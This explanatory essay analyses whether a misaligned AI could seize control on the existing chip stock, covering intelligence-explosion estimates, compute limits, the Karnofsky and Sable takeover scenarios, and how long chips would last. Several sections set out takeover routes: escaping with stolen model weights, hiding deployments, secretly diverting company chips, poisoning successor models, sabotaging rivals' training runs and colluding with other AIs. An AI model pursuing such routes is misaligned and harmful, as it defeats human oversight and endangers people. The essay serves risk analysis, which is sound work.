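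In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, estimated how large an intelligence explosion might be if one followed the full automation of AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth. These years are measured at the recent rate of progress, which came from chips and software together, but software would have to produce all of the gain alone. If training compute grows fivefold a year and training algorithms improve threefold, three years of progress amounts to a gain of more than 3,000-fold. Their estimate depends heavily on how much room for improvement software still has, which they had to guess.

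### Research needs chips too

Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and for training new models. He names experiments as one of the biggest possible obstacles to an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments and to training that never reached a product.

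An AI short of chips would have to choose between running workers and running experiments on them. Stopping all experiments would give it many more workers at once, but it could then find further software gains only by reasoning or by reusing old results. An estimate that counts every chip as running workers and also assumes rapid software gains is counting some chips twice.

More or better researchers might be able to compensate for limited compute by designing experiments more carefully, discarding bad ideas earlier and learning more from small tests. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of research compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as the relative cost of the two changed.

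If the resulting elasticity of substitution is above 1, researchers can replace compute well enough for an explosion to be possible. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers could start it by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

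Their first estimate was 2.58, well above 1. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies had shifted their spending towards it, as they would if compute could replace researchers.

Their second estimate was −0.10, which is effectively zero. It was based on how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could afford. Models grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still shifted spending towards running them. This suggests that researchers could not do without large experiments.

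The data can't settle which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute in most of those years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the ratio changed much, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

A frozen stock of chips differs from the history Whitfill and Wu studied in one way that helps the AI. If the largest training runs stop growing, full-size experiments stop growing too, and the AI can keep running as many of them each year as before. Better algorithms would not increase that number in their second model, because they make experiments and training more efficient by the same proportion. But the AI could test more ideas if it learned to predict full-size results from smaller experiments. With tests a thousandth of the size, it could try a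 thousand times as many. The dispute is therefore largely about whether AI researchers would keep getting better at such predictions.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues found another reason to doubt that past progress would continue on fixed chips. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), they retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then projected the results to the size of modern training runs. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, and only a factor of 2.6 did not depend on scale.

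A 2.6-fold improvement over 11 years is about 9% a year. At that rate, software would take about 14 years to make up for one missing year of chip growth, and it would not quite offset the loss of a tenth of the chips each year.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how progress could stall. Suppose a model's capability is C, the quality of its algorithms is A and its training compute is T, with

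C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, because the AI doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms.

They also reply that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to use ever more compute. Developers had little reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, and would have had trouble testing methods meant for machines they did not yet have. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for different improvements. University researchers, who have far fewer chips than companies, already do this to some extent.

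The figure of 9% a year is probably too pessimistic for another reason. Even if the stock were frozen, developers would still have much larger computers than in 2012. An AI would keep all the gains that today's scale makes possible, and could find others that work at that scale. It could also combine chips now divided among many companies. OpenAI was using only about a tenth of the working stock at the end of 2025, so an AI with access to all of it could increase the largest training runs roughly tenfold. At the recent rate of fivefold a year, that would allow about 17 months of further growth. The chips would have to stop running AI workers during training, and data centres on different continents would have to work together.

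### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that seemed to show AI progress accelerating sharply. The data give the pretraining loss of 13 models released since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

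METR fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. If better algorithms caused most of the acceleration, pre-2026 estimates of software gains would be too low.

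A model's loss falls when developers use better algorithms, more compute or better data. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how much compute went into each model, and Cunningham and colleagues note that public estimates have been uncertain for models released since 2024.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks known events explain most of the change. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research, and used compute that had sat unused. Some of that is a real software gain, but OpenAI could catch up on two years of delayed progress only once. An AI could not count on the same pace in later years, particularly if it had no unused chips.

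Another commenter, nostalgebraist (2024), observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun two years earlier, that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI's acceleration came before coding agents were much use, at about the time it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic may have made the same change later, although many people credit coding agents for its acceleration. If so, each company had a single increase in speed, which is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than two successive increases would be.

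Even a fall in loss that came entirely from software would not translate directly into e. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Loss also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. A larger model may predict text better but need more chips per worker, in which case an AI with a fixed stock of chips would have better workers but fewer of them.

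### A new kind of AI

All of these figures extrapolate from language models. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argues that a different kind of AI could make these estimates irrelevant. He thinks language models are unlikely to lead to superintelligence. The human brain shows that a general learning system can master new fields without the enormous collections of text that language models need. If researchers discovered how to build such a system, it might need only about one chip for each human equivalent, and they might need little further research to turn an unimpressive early version into superintelligence.

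At one chip per worker, about fourteen times Epoch AI's median of 0.07, the whole stock at the end of 2025 would run only 16 million of Byrnes's workers. But each of them could learn any job that a person can do at a computer, and perhaps do it much better. An AI with a tenth of the stock would have 1.6 million such workers, who could be more useful for planning a takeover than a far larger number of chatbots.

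One objection is that nobody has built such a system. The brain shows that one is possible, but not that anyone will discover how to build it soon or that it will run well on chips designed for other work. Early versions of a technology also tend to be inefficient. The first brain-like AI might need hundreds of chips to match one person, in which case its developers would have time to notice what they had built before it could run in large numbers.

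Byrnes's estimate of one chip is also uncertain. It is reasonable, since the earlier comparisons with the brain put k between about 0.2 and 5. But a brain-like AI might also need as much memory as the brain appears to have, or years of experience before it became useful. Copies could share what one of them had learned, which would reduce the experience each one needed.

His argument is hard to test because, if he is right, there will be little warning. Slow progress in brain-like AI today would be consistent both with a sudden discovery later and with there being nothing to discover. The argument mainly widens the range of possibilities to include an AI that needs few chips. The trend in language models can't rule out such an AI, and restricting the growth of the chip stock would do little to stop it.

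### Where software gains run out

Any kind of AI would eventually run out of software improvements, as Cotra expects. Chan and colleagues agree that returns to research must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, but say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

At Epoch's median, one H100-equivalent runs about 14 workers today. By a rough calculation, the same chip would run nearly 5,000 in five years and about 1.7 million in ten if software kept improving 3.22-fold a year. Each of the 1.7 million would have about a billion operations a second, a millionth of the 10^15 sometimes attributed to the brain. At that speed, a model of the size Epoch guessed for GPT-5 would take one to nine minutes to produce a single token.

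## Whether an AI could seize control without adding chips

An AI with millions of workers would still have to turn their work into power over people. The argument that it could do this with existing chips has four premises:

1. The chips already installed can run AI workers that are numerous or skilled enough to win a contest with humanity.
2. A misaligned AI can use enough of those chips for its own ends, and keep people from switching them off, until it has won.
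3. Work done on a computer can give the AI command of the people and machines it needs in the physical world.
4. People, and any AIs on their side, do not become strong enough in the meantime to stop it.

"Without adding chips" could mean that an AI wins with only the chips it had at the start, or that it keeps acquiring chips people have built, which increases its share of the stock (s) without it having to manufacture any. The second is easier to believe, and it happens in the two best-known accounts of an AI takeover.

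### Many AIs of human ability

Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes deliberately considers AIs that are about as capable as people rather than superintelligent, but supposes there are several hundred million of them. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

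With existing chips, this comparison requires nearly all of the world's AIs to work together. At a k of 0.07, the chips running at the end of 2025 could support about 230 million workers, or about 5% of a working-age population of 5 billion. An AI with a tenth of those chips could support workers equal to less than 0.5% of that population. Karnofsky assumes that AIs would coordinate, so his version of the first premise depends on that assumption as well as on the number of chips.

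Karnofsky concedes that if everyone realised what the AIs were doing, people could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the hardware. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers safely. Human allies might buy one in their own names, or the AIs might stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing the company's work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons or allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

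He also considers a world in which people are cautious and run very few human-level AIs. An enormous number of chips would then be doing other work, and any of them could run more AIs. A single AI that broke into a few servers could recruit some people, earn money and rent more machines, and it might look like an ordinary trading firm. This AI would start with almost none of the existing chips and need to acquire a great many of them.

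### One superhuman AI

In Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a single AI system called Sable takes over. Its fictional maker, Galvanic, runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on hard mathematics problems. The world's leading AI supercomputer had that many chips in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). If each chip is an H100, 200,000 is about 1.25% of the stock running at the end of 2025.

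Sable thinks in lists of numbers instead of words, and each chip produces a hundred of these lists a second. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares Yudkowsky and Soares's book with a video version, quotes their estimate that a person would need 14,000 years to think as much as Sable does overnight, if each list were worth one English word. At the 200 words a minute they assume for a person, Sable's 200,000 chips would match about 6 million people thinking at once.

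Galvanic then sells Sable to other companies, whose copies begin to cooperate. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the copies steal the file that contains the model and obtain 2,000 chips to run a central copy that nobody monitors. By the same measure, those chips match only 60,000 people, so most of Sable's labour comes from copies that customers run on their own machines. Several months later, Sable causes a pandemic. In the emergency, people devote every AI chip in the world to running a smaller version of Sable, which designs treatments, and they build robots to replace the workers who have died. Sable becomes a superintelligence only three years after leaving the laboratory.

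| | Karnofsky's AIs | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | About human level | Superhuman, and eventually superintelligent |
| Compute at the start | Enough to run several hundred million copies for a year | 200,000 chips for 16 hours |
| Compute after escaping control | Not specified | 2,000 chips for the central copy, plus copies on customers' machines |
| Compute added before victory | Rented or purchased servers, and possibly factories | Eventually every AI chip in the world |

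In both accounts, the AI therefore gains a great deal of compute before it has won. Sable doesn't have to make any chips, because people hand over the ones they already have. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that Sable avoids killing everyone at once because it could not survive without people to maintain the data centres.

Sable also forgoes further training, a source of growth assumed in the estimates of software gains. It wants to improve itself, but training might change its goals, and it isn't yet clever enough to redesign itself safely by hand. A real misaligned AI might have the same worry. If so, it could still make its code run faster, but it might refuse to train a more capable successor until it had worked out how to make the successor share its goals.

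Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI would need all this extra compute. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as it could, and the story could have gone straight from the test to superintelligence. In that version, Sable might win with only the 200,000 chips it started with. That would require a software intelligence explosion on one company's hardware. Evidence is divided on whether this is possible, and the story can't settle the question. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, makes the same complaint about the whole book, which it says relies on parables and theoretical arguments.

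The book does argue that an AI could win without being a superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), it claims that even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people, because it could copy itself, think faster and work day and night. This is close to Karnofsky's argument, and it makes the number of chips important again, because extra copies and faster thinking both require chips.

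Alexander also objects to the assumption that Sable becomes much more intelligent when it runs on more chips at once. He considers this unjustified and says it makes one AI suddenly dangerous while its competitors are still harmless. AI in Context left this ability out of its video version, in which Sable runs as many separate copies, more like today's models. AI in Context argues that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

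### Keeping the chips running

Several of Sable's successes depend on other people's carelessness. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) points out that Galvanic does no real safety testing and that hundreds of companies adopt Sable just as uncritically. Better security could keep an AI from stealing its own model file, and cheap language models could continuously check its memory, messages and output for signs of a plot.

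Kraus finds it implausible that the world would give so little attention to an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. Sable could prove it but holds back to avoid notice. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI in September 2026 (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), so Kraus seems right that people would notice the danger, although noticing it would not by itself secure the data centres.

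METR's *Progress Report* (2026) and the incidents of 2026, one of which Chan and colleagues describe, suggest that AI agents could already use computers without permission and plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment. They also suggest that agents could not yet hide a large deployment from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

### Small forces with local allies

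Neither Karnofsky's AIs nor Sable could win without getting people to act for them. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that small forces have won this way before, citing three conquerors of the early 1500s. He was responding to people he had talked to who seemed to assume that an AI starting out in one laboratory would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would take almost godlike technology.

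Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

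Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of the conquistadors' success. They were also good at strategy and diplomacy: they knew when they could break a promise, and they found local groups who wanted to overthrow the existing rulers. When Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, so the attacker never has to defeat everyone at once. An AI might advise one group of people in a conflict with another, and by the end the winners might be taking orders from it.

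The Spanish part of Cortés's army only doubled, but the whole army grew at least 160-fold. This suggests that an AI could gain strength without gaining chips, with people supplying most of what it added. Cortés could not have won with his original 500 men, though, and the precedent gives no reason to think that an AI could win without adding anything.

The usual objection to this history is that disease weakened the defenders. Smallpox killed many people during the war in Mexico, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. In response to critics, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. He notes in *predictions questions about conquistadors* that Cortés ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. Afonso had no help from disease, but he was trying to hold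 ports rather than rule the empires behind them, so his case is evidence for a much smaller kind of conquest.

A commenter on that post argues, citing recent historians, that the Spaniards controlled far less than the word "conquest" implies. The Spaniards brought down new and unpopular empires with the help of those empires' enemies. They did much worse against the Maya, whose political divisions made them more resilient, and the Portuguese achieved little in Japan or China. Kokotajlo replies that the decisive point comes when people lose their last realistic chance to drive the invaders out, even if full control takes another century. This is a sensible test for an AI takeover too, but the Maya example suggests that a world of nearly 200 countries might be harder to capture than an empire with one emperor.

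Kokotajlo also attributes much of the conquerors' skill to experience. The Spaniards and Portuguese had been raiding and colonising for decades, and Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out. No AI has that kind of experience. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence could take its place, and future AIs may well have it. However, METR found that the models it examined in early 2026 could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but did much worse at challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of opponents.

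The analogy to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is weakest on hardware. An AI runs on chips in buildings that other people own, power and guard, so they could switch it off. The Aztecs had no comparable control over the Spaniards. Spain also sent reinforcements, and an AI limited to existing chips has no similar source of them. People defending themselves against an AI would also have other AIs to help them, while the Aztecs had no Spaniards on their side.

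### Experiments and supplies

Even with allies, an AI might have to wait for things that thinking cannot speed up. Kraus observes that intelligence is not the same as power, and doubts that an AI could quickly invent decisive weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would run simulations, learn more from existing data, design its technology with large margins for error, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could save a lot of time, but still thinks that an invention like Sable's microscopic self-copying factories might be very hard, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

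Chan and colleagues agree that even AIs far more capable than people might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments take time and specialised materials need supply chains. Armies have similar limits. An AI that took command of a fleet of drones would still need people to fuel, repair and rearm them.

Physical delays are a serious objection to a fast takeover, but they give an AI no reason to want more chips. If a laboratory test takes three months, an AI with ten million workers has to wait as long for the result as one with a million. People trying to stop the AI would face delays too, and theirs could be longer. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

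An AI might also avoid inventing anything physical. Kokotajlo thinks better software might be enough, for example to pilot existing military drones, analyse intelligence or write propaganda. This plan would avoid laboratory delays, but it would still be open to Steckler's objection that weapons already in human hands are very hard to take over.

### A fixed number of chips in a growing world

Suppose an AI could get past all these obstacles, given enough time. It might still fall behind, because other people keep buying chips. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year and the AI adds nothing, its share after t years is:

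s(t) = s(0) / 3.3^t

The following table applies this to an AI that starts with a tenth of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | 16 | 53 | 174 |
| The AI's chips (millions) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The AI's share | 10% | 3% | 0.9% |
| Other chips for each of the AI's | 9 | 32 | 108 |

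Better software would not stop this decline if everyone had it. If software improved 3.2-fold each year, the AI's workforce would grow from 23 million to about 240 million in two years, but its rivals could use the same improvements on over a hundred times as many chips. To keep up, the AI would need a further 3.3-fold gain each year that its rivals did not share, for a total of more than tenfold a year. That is faster than any of the estimates of past progress, so the AI would probably need a software intelligence explosion that it could keep to itself.

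The decline matters much less to an AI that acts quickly. Its share would fall from 10% to about 9% in one month and to 7.4% in three. Growth in the stock may also slow. If the stock only doubled each year, the AI would still have 2.5% of it after two years.

Most of the other chips run chatbots, recommend videos or do other work unrelated to security. Their owners could use some of them against a hostile AI, but only after discovering it. An AI that stayed hidden could be outnumbered a hundred to one by chips that nobody was using to look for it. Extra chips would also do little to help defenders who were waiting on laboratory work or supplies.

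### Escaped copies and insiders

An escaped copy of an AI is in the worst position. Sable's central copy has 2,000 chips, or about 0.0125% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. After two years of growth in the rest of the world, its share would be 0.001%. It would have to add chips, and each server it rented or broke into would give someone another chance to notice it. In both Karnofsky's story and Sable's, an AI gets out of this position, but only by acquiring far more compute.

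An AI that stays inside a leading company doesn't have this problem, because its owner buys chips for it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025, about 17-fold. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, it grew about 11-fold in that time. An AI that ran on all of OpenAI's chips would have increased its share of the world's compute by about half without stealing or renting any. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

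But an AI doesn't control every chip it runs on. Most chips in such a fleet would be running work for customers and researchers, so the AI would have to divert them secretly, or wait and take them all at once.

An insider could also lose its chips when the company released a new model. The company buys chips to run its best AI, so a successor with different goals would get the whole fleet. To keep benefiting from the company's spending, the insider would have to pass its goals on to that successor. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AIs could "poison" the development of their successors, and Sable does something similar when it replaces the model that Galvanic is about to release with one of its own design. If companies can prevent this kind of interference, an insider has perhaps months to act, however fast the fleet is growing.

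The relative-compute objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an escaped copy that needs years to prepare could take over, but a weak reason to doubt that an insider could if it can influence its successors.

### Holding rivals back

An AI could try to stop its rivals' growth instead of matching it. SuperSummary describes how Sable corrupts competitors' training runs, creates scandals, sets researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into new chips. It still can't reach some military laboratories, which keep their computers off the internet, and this is partly why it turns to more drastic measures.

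Freezing the world's chip stock would not be enough for an AI to take over. An AI with 10% of the chips would keep its share, but the other 90% would still belong to others. It would also need to capture those chips, disable them, or win before anyone used them against it.

Disrupting chip production could also hurt the AI. A few firms make nearly all advanced chips, so trouble at any of them would slow everyone down. But the AI would lose its source of replacements, and chip buyers worldwide would want to know the cause. An AI inside a fast-growing company would be cutting off its own supply. An escaped copy would gain more from a freeze in production but have fewer ways to cause one.

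Interfering with rivals' software would be less conspicuous. A data centre adds nothing to its owner's strength if it spends three months on a failed training run, and training runs have failed without sabotage. But the AI would have to do this to several well-defended companies at once without any of them detecting it. Sable gains much more when its rivals choose to run it on their chips.

### Which side other AIs would take

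If many companies and governments have powerful AIs, they might keep one another in check. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many stories about dangerous technology, but thinks it fails if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans, regardless of which company owned which chips.

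Such an alliance would increase an AI's compute faster than any purchase could. The AIs at the five leading developers together ran on about 38% of the working stock at the end of 2025. If one of them had a tenth of the stock, it could nearly quadruple its share by winning over the others, without anyone making or moving a chip.

But AIs that disagree with people may also disagree with one another. If one AI wants to cover the world with solar panels and another wants something quite different, a takeover by either would ruin the other's plans. The second AI might do better to report the first one's plot and keep working for people, particularly if they rewarded it. Kraus adds that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect the AIs to collude, because people would not know how to steer any of them well enough to keep them on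 humanity's side, and the AIs could make a deal among themselves that excluded humans.

The conquistadors offer some support for that view. Cortés defeated a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war during their conquest, yet the Spaniards still won. Kokotajlo concludes that AIs could take over even while competing fiercely. He also says that the conquistadors were presumably united in the ways that mattered, and nobody knows whether that would be true of AIs from different companies. The local groups who joined the Spaniards against the Aztecs are an equally relevant precedent. The Spaniards later betrayed them, which gives AIs a reason to be wary of alliances.

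There would also be fewer independent AIs than copies, because a million copies of one model would probably share its goals and so would not check one another. A draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the polarity problem draft*, describes a case in which each new AI as capable as a human has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If five developers each had one such AI and the chances were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one shared those values. The real chances would not be independent, because the developers use similar training methods and could all make the same mistake.

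One loyal AI might be enough to stop a takeover even if it had few chips, because exposing a plot takes much less work than carrying one out, and people could then shut down the machines involved. SpaceXAI had only about a tenth of the five developers' compute, and an AI on that hardware could not defeat the other four developers' AIs, but it might be able to expose them. It would first have to find evidence that people believed, and the other AIs would have good reason to leave it out of their plans.

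## How long the existing chips would last without replacements

An AI that had taken control could still lose its supply of new chips if a war destroyed the fabs, or if the engineers died or refused to work. The chip stock (K) could then only shrink. Companies often replace chips that still work, so the age at which they replace them is a poor guide to how fast the stock would shrink.

### Outdated chips and broken chips

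A chip's physical life ends when it fails beyond repair. Its economic life ends earlier, when newer chips do so much more work that the old one isn't worth the electricity and floor space it uses. Accountants spread a chip's cost over the years its owner expects to use it, and they try to match that period to its economic life.

Epoch AI assumes the price of a given AI chip falls by 30% a year, which fits reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release. At that rate, a five-year-old chip is worth 17% of what it cost, even if it runs as fast as it did when new.

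Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Volta chips, which date from 2017, supplied 96% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips at the start of 2020 and only 2% at the end of 2024. But the total computing power of the Volta chips in use had fallen by only about a quarter from its peak by then. Their share fell so far because Nvidia sold so many newer chips. An AI that couldn't get newer chips would have no reason to retire its old ones, unless it had only enough electricity to run the most efficient ones.

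AI Impacts puts the lifetime of GPUs (the kind of AI chip Nvidia makes) at about 5 to 7 years. Epoch AI found estimates ranging from 3 years to more than 9.

### What the failure records count

The best-known record of chip failures is Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3.1 405B model. According to Epoch AI, Meta ran 16,384 H100s for 54 days and recorded 268 GPU-related failures, or about five a day. That is one failure for every 9 years of running a single chip, or an annual rate of about 11%.

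Failures were much more frequent in an older record, from the US supercomputer Titan. Researchers followed its 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. If each failure had destroyed a chip and nobody had replaced any, only about an eighth of the GPUs would have been left after six years.

Epoch AI notes that not all of these failures were catastrophic, so 2.9 and 9 years are lower bounds on how long the chips last. Other records count interruptions of many kinds. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on faults in computer networks, reports that Meta had to restart the training of an earlier model, OPT-175B, more than 105 times in about 60 days on 992 A100s. It also cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that averaged 56.6 hours between failures at best. The following table converts all four records to chip-years (one chip running for one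 year).

| Record | What it counts | Chip-years per event |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Restarts of the training run | 1.6 |
| Titan | GPU failures | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPU-related failures | 9 |
| 3,000-GPU cluster | Failures, at the cluster's best | 19 |

Most of the twelvefold spread probably reflects differences in what people counted. One loose cable can stop a training run that spans a thousand chips, and the run can start again without anyone discarding a chip. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, notes that Meta spent 56% of the actual training time on OPT-175B dealing with failures. That figure is weak evidence of how many chips failed permanently.

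Data from working fleets have the same limitation. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui (2025) studied two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system that includes A40, A100 and H100 chips. A larger system of this kind would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than its work required, to cover for those out of service. For an AI with a fixed stock, that would be a one-time reduction in usable chips, whereas permanent losses would grow each year.

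Newer chips are not clearly more durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s. But Cui found that the rest of the GPU hardware had errors more than 30 times as often as the memory, so more frequent memory errors don't necessarily shorten a chip's life much. The most vulnerable part was a small processor that Nvidia had recently added to manage the rest of the chip.

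None of these records follows a large group of modern AI chips until they wear out. Most of the world's stock is less than two years old, and a 54-day training run is too short to show how often chips fail in their eighth year.

### The decay calculation

If a constant fraction of the surviving chips fails each year, the stock declines exponentially:

K(t) = K0 × exp(−δt)

K0 is the stock of chips when production stops, t is the number of years since then, and δ is the annual rate of loss. Counting every Llama failure as a dead chip gives a δ of 0.11. If half of those chips were repairable, δ would be about 0.05. A δ of 0.15 allows for some ageing or poor maintenance. The last row of the table uses Titan's rate and again treats every failure as permanent.

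| Annual loss rate (δ) | Half-life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Yearly software gain that offsets the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 78% | 61% | 1.05-fold |
| 10% | 7 years | 61% | 37% | 1.11-fold |
| 15% | 4.6 years | 47% | 22% | 1.16-fold |
| 34% (Titan) | 2 years | 18% | 3% | 1.41-fold |

These losses are slow compared with the recent growth of the stock. The stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and if 10% of the chips failed each year, it would take about 12 years to shrink by the same factor. If an AI lost access to new chips at the end of 2026, the stock in the late 2030s would therefore still be as large as it was at the end of 2025.

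Chip failures are also slow compared with recent software gains. If software kept improving about 3.2-fold a year, the number of AI workers would nearly triple each year even if a tenth of the chips failed annually. If software instead improved at that pace for two years and then stopped, those gains would increase the workforce roughly tenfold, and chip failures would take until year 23 to bring it back to its original size. At Titan's loss rate, that would happen in year 7.

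The loss of chips matters once software gains slow to about the same rate. If only the gains that don't depend on scale continued, at about 9% a year, a 10% loss rate would shrink the workforce by a little over 1% a year. An AI that only wanted to keep control could tolerate that for decades, but it could not expand.

An AI could also make its chips last longer by running fewer of them at once. Suppose it ran a tenth of its stock and stored the rest as spares. If 10% of the running chips failed each year, it would use up 1% of the original stock annually. The spares would then last 90 years, provided they did not deteriorate in storage. The AI's workforce would be only a tenth as large from the start, though. That might be enough to keep control of a world that had already stopped resisting, but probably not to win a war.

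### If chips wear out together

The exponential formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. But many machines rarely fail for some years, and then most wear out at about the same age.

Epoch AI makes this second assumption in its estimates of Nvidia's installed computing power. It assumes GPUs last 5 years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so about two thirds would fail between 3.5 and 6.5 years after installation. The two assumptions give similar results at first but very different ones later.

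| Years after installation | Left at a constant 10% loss rate | Left if lives average 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 50% |
| 8 | 45% | 2% |
| 10 | 37% | Less than 0.1% |

Under the second assumption, an AI would have more chips than expected for about four years and then lose nearly all of them over the next four. In the eighth year, the number of surviving chips would fall by a factor of four. That is faster than the central estimate of recent software progress, so software gains could not make up for the losses for long.

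But Epoch AI chose 5 years as a midpoint between the conflicting estimates, not from observed failures of AI chips at that age. It had little need for a more precise figure, because most chips in use are still new. Changing the average life from 3 years to 9 raised its estimate of total computing power only from about 3 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^21 operations per second, and the growth rate stayed at 2.3-fold a year.

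Uncertainty about the average life of a chip barely affects today's estimates, but it would matter much more once production stopped. Six years after installation, about 2% of the chips would be left if they lasted 3 years on average, and about 98% if they lasted 9, so the average life would determine whether an AI still had a workforce.

An AI could try to make its chips last longer by running them cooler and at lower power, keeping out dust, and repairing servers with parts from broken ones. This should help, though no published record shows by how much.

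### Power, cooling and repairs

A working chip is useless without electricity and cooling. The decay formula leaves these out, but one more term can include them:

K(t) = K0 × exp(−δt) × p(t)

Here p is the fraction of surviving chips that still have power, cooling and a network connection. Chip failures reduce K by a few percent a year, but a blackout can reduce p to nearly zero within hours. Data centres have backup generators, but someone has to deliver fuel for them.

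Network equipment seems to be a smaller problem. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where each month 0.057% of the links between servers and the switches in their racks failed, and about 0.051% of the switches had a critical error or crashed. Both rates are less than 1% a year. A dead switch can cut off every server that relies on it, so Alibaba connects each server to two switches.

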